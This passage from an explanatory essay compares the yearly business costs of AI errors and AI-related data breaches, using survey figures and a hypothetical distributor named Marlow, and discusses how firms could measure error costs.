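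Suppose instead that Marlow lets an agent approve refunds of up to $100, and it misreads the returns policy and approves 400 refunds of $100 that customers were not owed, losing Marlow $40,000. The agent needed permission to approve refunds, and each one was within the limit. Marlow could add a daily limit, but the main fault is the agent's judgement, so a better model or clearer instructions would help more than a new token.

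### Frequency and severity

Even if wrong output is more common than breaches, it may cost less in total. For a group of firms, the yearly cost of one kind of failure is

total cost = number of firms × share affected × average yearly cost per affected firm

If wrong output harms 30 per cent of firms and breaches of their AI harm 6 per cent, breaches cost more in total only if the average yearly cost per harmed firm is more than five times as high for breaches as for wrong output. The 30 per cent is McKinsey's figure for inaccuracy, while the 6 per cent rests on an assumption about how many firms have a data breach of any kind in a year.

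Kumari gives IBM's average for all data breaches as $4.99 million. With that as *b*, the calculation shows how expensive wrong output would have to be for the totals to match:

| Firms with an AI breach, per 100 | Breaches cost more in total if each costs more than | Equal totals if wrong output costs each affected firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 times as much | $0.33 million |
| 6 | 5 times as much | $1.0 million |
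| 10 | 3 times as much | $1.66 million |

An average of $1 million per affected firm seems high for wrong output, since most errors probably cost little more than the time spent correcting them. If the true average is lower, breaches cost more in total. But IBM's average is for breaches of thousands of records, and smaller breaches would usually cost less. If the average AI breach cost $1 million, wrong output would need to cost only $200,000 per affected firm for the two totals to be equal in the middle row.

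Rare, expensive errors could also change the result. If 29 of the 30 firms lost $20,000 each and the last one lost $30 million through a faulty pricing model, wrong output would cost $30.58 million in total, compared with $29.94 million for six breaches at IBM's average. A survey of a few hundred firms could easily miss the one with the large loss, and would then put the average at $20,000.

The calculation should also use the cost for a year rather than for one event, because most firms in BSI's study had several failures. It should not count the same loss twice, since a firm whose agent mistakenly sends out a customer list might report both an AI error and a breach.

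Marlow needs more than totals to decide what to pay for. Suppose it could spend the same money on either of two measures. Narrowing its agents' access would lower its yearly chance of a breach from 6 to 3 per cent, while having staff check more of the model's output would lower its yearly chance of a harmful error from 30 to 20 per cent. At IBM's average breach cost of $4.99 million, narrower access would prevent an expected loss of about $150,000 a year (0.03 × $4.99 million). More checking would prevent a larger loss only if harmful errors cost an affected firm over $1.5 million a year. A distributor of Marlow's size would probably lose less than IBM's average in a breach, which would lower that threshold. Narrower access would also prevent some accidents like the April deletion, which this comparison leaves out.

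### What is known about the cost of wrong output

The main difficulty is that *w* is unknown. IBM studies the cost of data breaches every year, and even if its averages are rough, they come from organisations that had a breach. Published figures for wrong output are less direct.

EY's figures are too broad for a clean comparison between breaches and other AI failures. EY reports that 55 per cent of the UK organisations (which it calls "nearly two-thirds") lost more than $1 million to AI-related risks. That implies an average loss of at least about $540,000 across all of them, even if the 55 per cent counts only the organisations that reported losses. A 6 per cent chance of a $4.99 million breach amounts to an expected loss of about $300,000 per firm. EY's total may include breaches and certainly covers more than wrong output, so it is only weak evidence that other AI losses are at least comparable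 to those from breaches. The losses are also respondents' own estimates, the kind of survey answer that Florêncio and Herley trusted least.

BSI had the consultancy Alma Economics model the cost of each type of failure, excluding regulators' fines. Mynavi News reports the estimates as the largest share of market revenue that could be at risk in a year:

| Type of failure | Revenue at risk, up to |
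|---|---|
| Agents | 3.6% |
| False or invented output | 2.5% |
| Biased or discriminatory decisions | 0.3% |
| Customer service chatbots | 0.1% |

These are estimates of exposure, much too high to use as actual losses. For a company with $1 billion in revenue, 2.5 per cent would mean losing $25 million a year to false output, as much as five average data breaches cost. Yet only 27 per cent of the firms with an AI failure in BSI's own survey reported any financial loss. The figure for agents is even harder to compare with actual losses, because only 13 per cent of the firms used agents at full scale.

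The ranking may still be informative. An agent can act on its mistake immediately, while a person may catch a false answer before acting on it, so it is reasonable that agents rank highest in the model. The low figure for chatbots is also plausible if most of their errors lead to a small refund or an apology. But Alma Economics did not model attacks as a separate type of failure, so the ranking does not show where they would fall.

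Ordinary business records would provide better evidence, but they seldom separate AI errors from other mistakes. When Marlow refunded the customer who had bought a custom part because of the chatbot's false promise, its accounts probably showed a normal return. They would not show the staff time spent on her complaint.

Court rulings give more detail about individual cases, including what the system said, who relied on it and what the firm had to pay. But they are a poor basis for estimating the average cost of a failure, because firms usually settle disputes over small refunds. The cases that reach a judgment are likely to involve larger sums or an unsettled point of law. Awards also exclude the firm's own legal costs and the revenue lost when customers left without suing.

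Insurance claims could cover many more cases, but an insurer might pay for a false promise to a customer under a liability policy and for a leaked database under a cyber policy. Comparing payouts under the two policies would not show how much was due to AI unless the insurer recorded that with each claim. Claims data would also leave out losses below the firm's deductible, which would probably exclude most wrong answers but few serious breaches.

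Marlow could begin to measure *w* by adding "AI error" to the reasons staff can select for a refund and recording the hours they spend on each case. Mills similarly recommends tracking measures such as factual corrections that users see and incorrect tool calls, instead of relying on benchmark scores. If Marlow recorded the costs of security incidents the same way, it could compare the two without depending on IBM's average or BSI's model.
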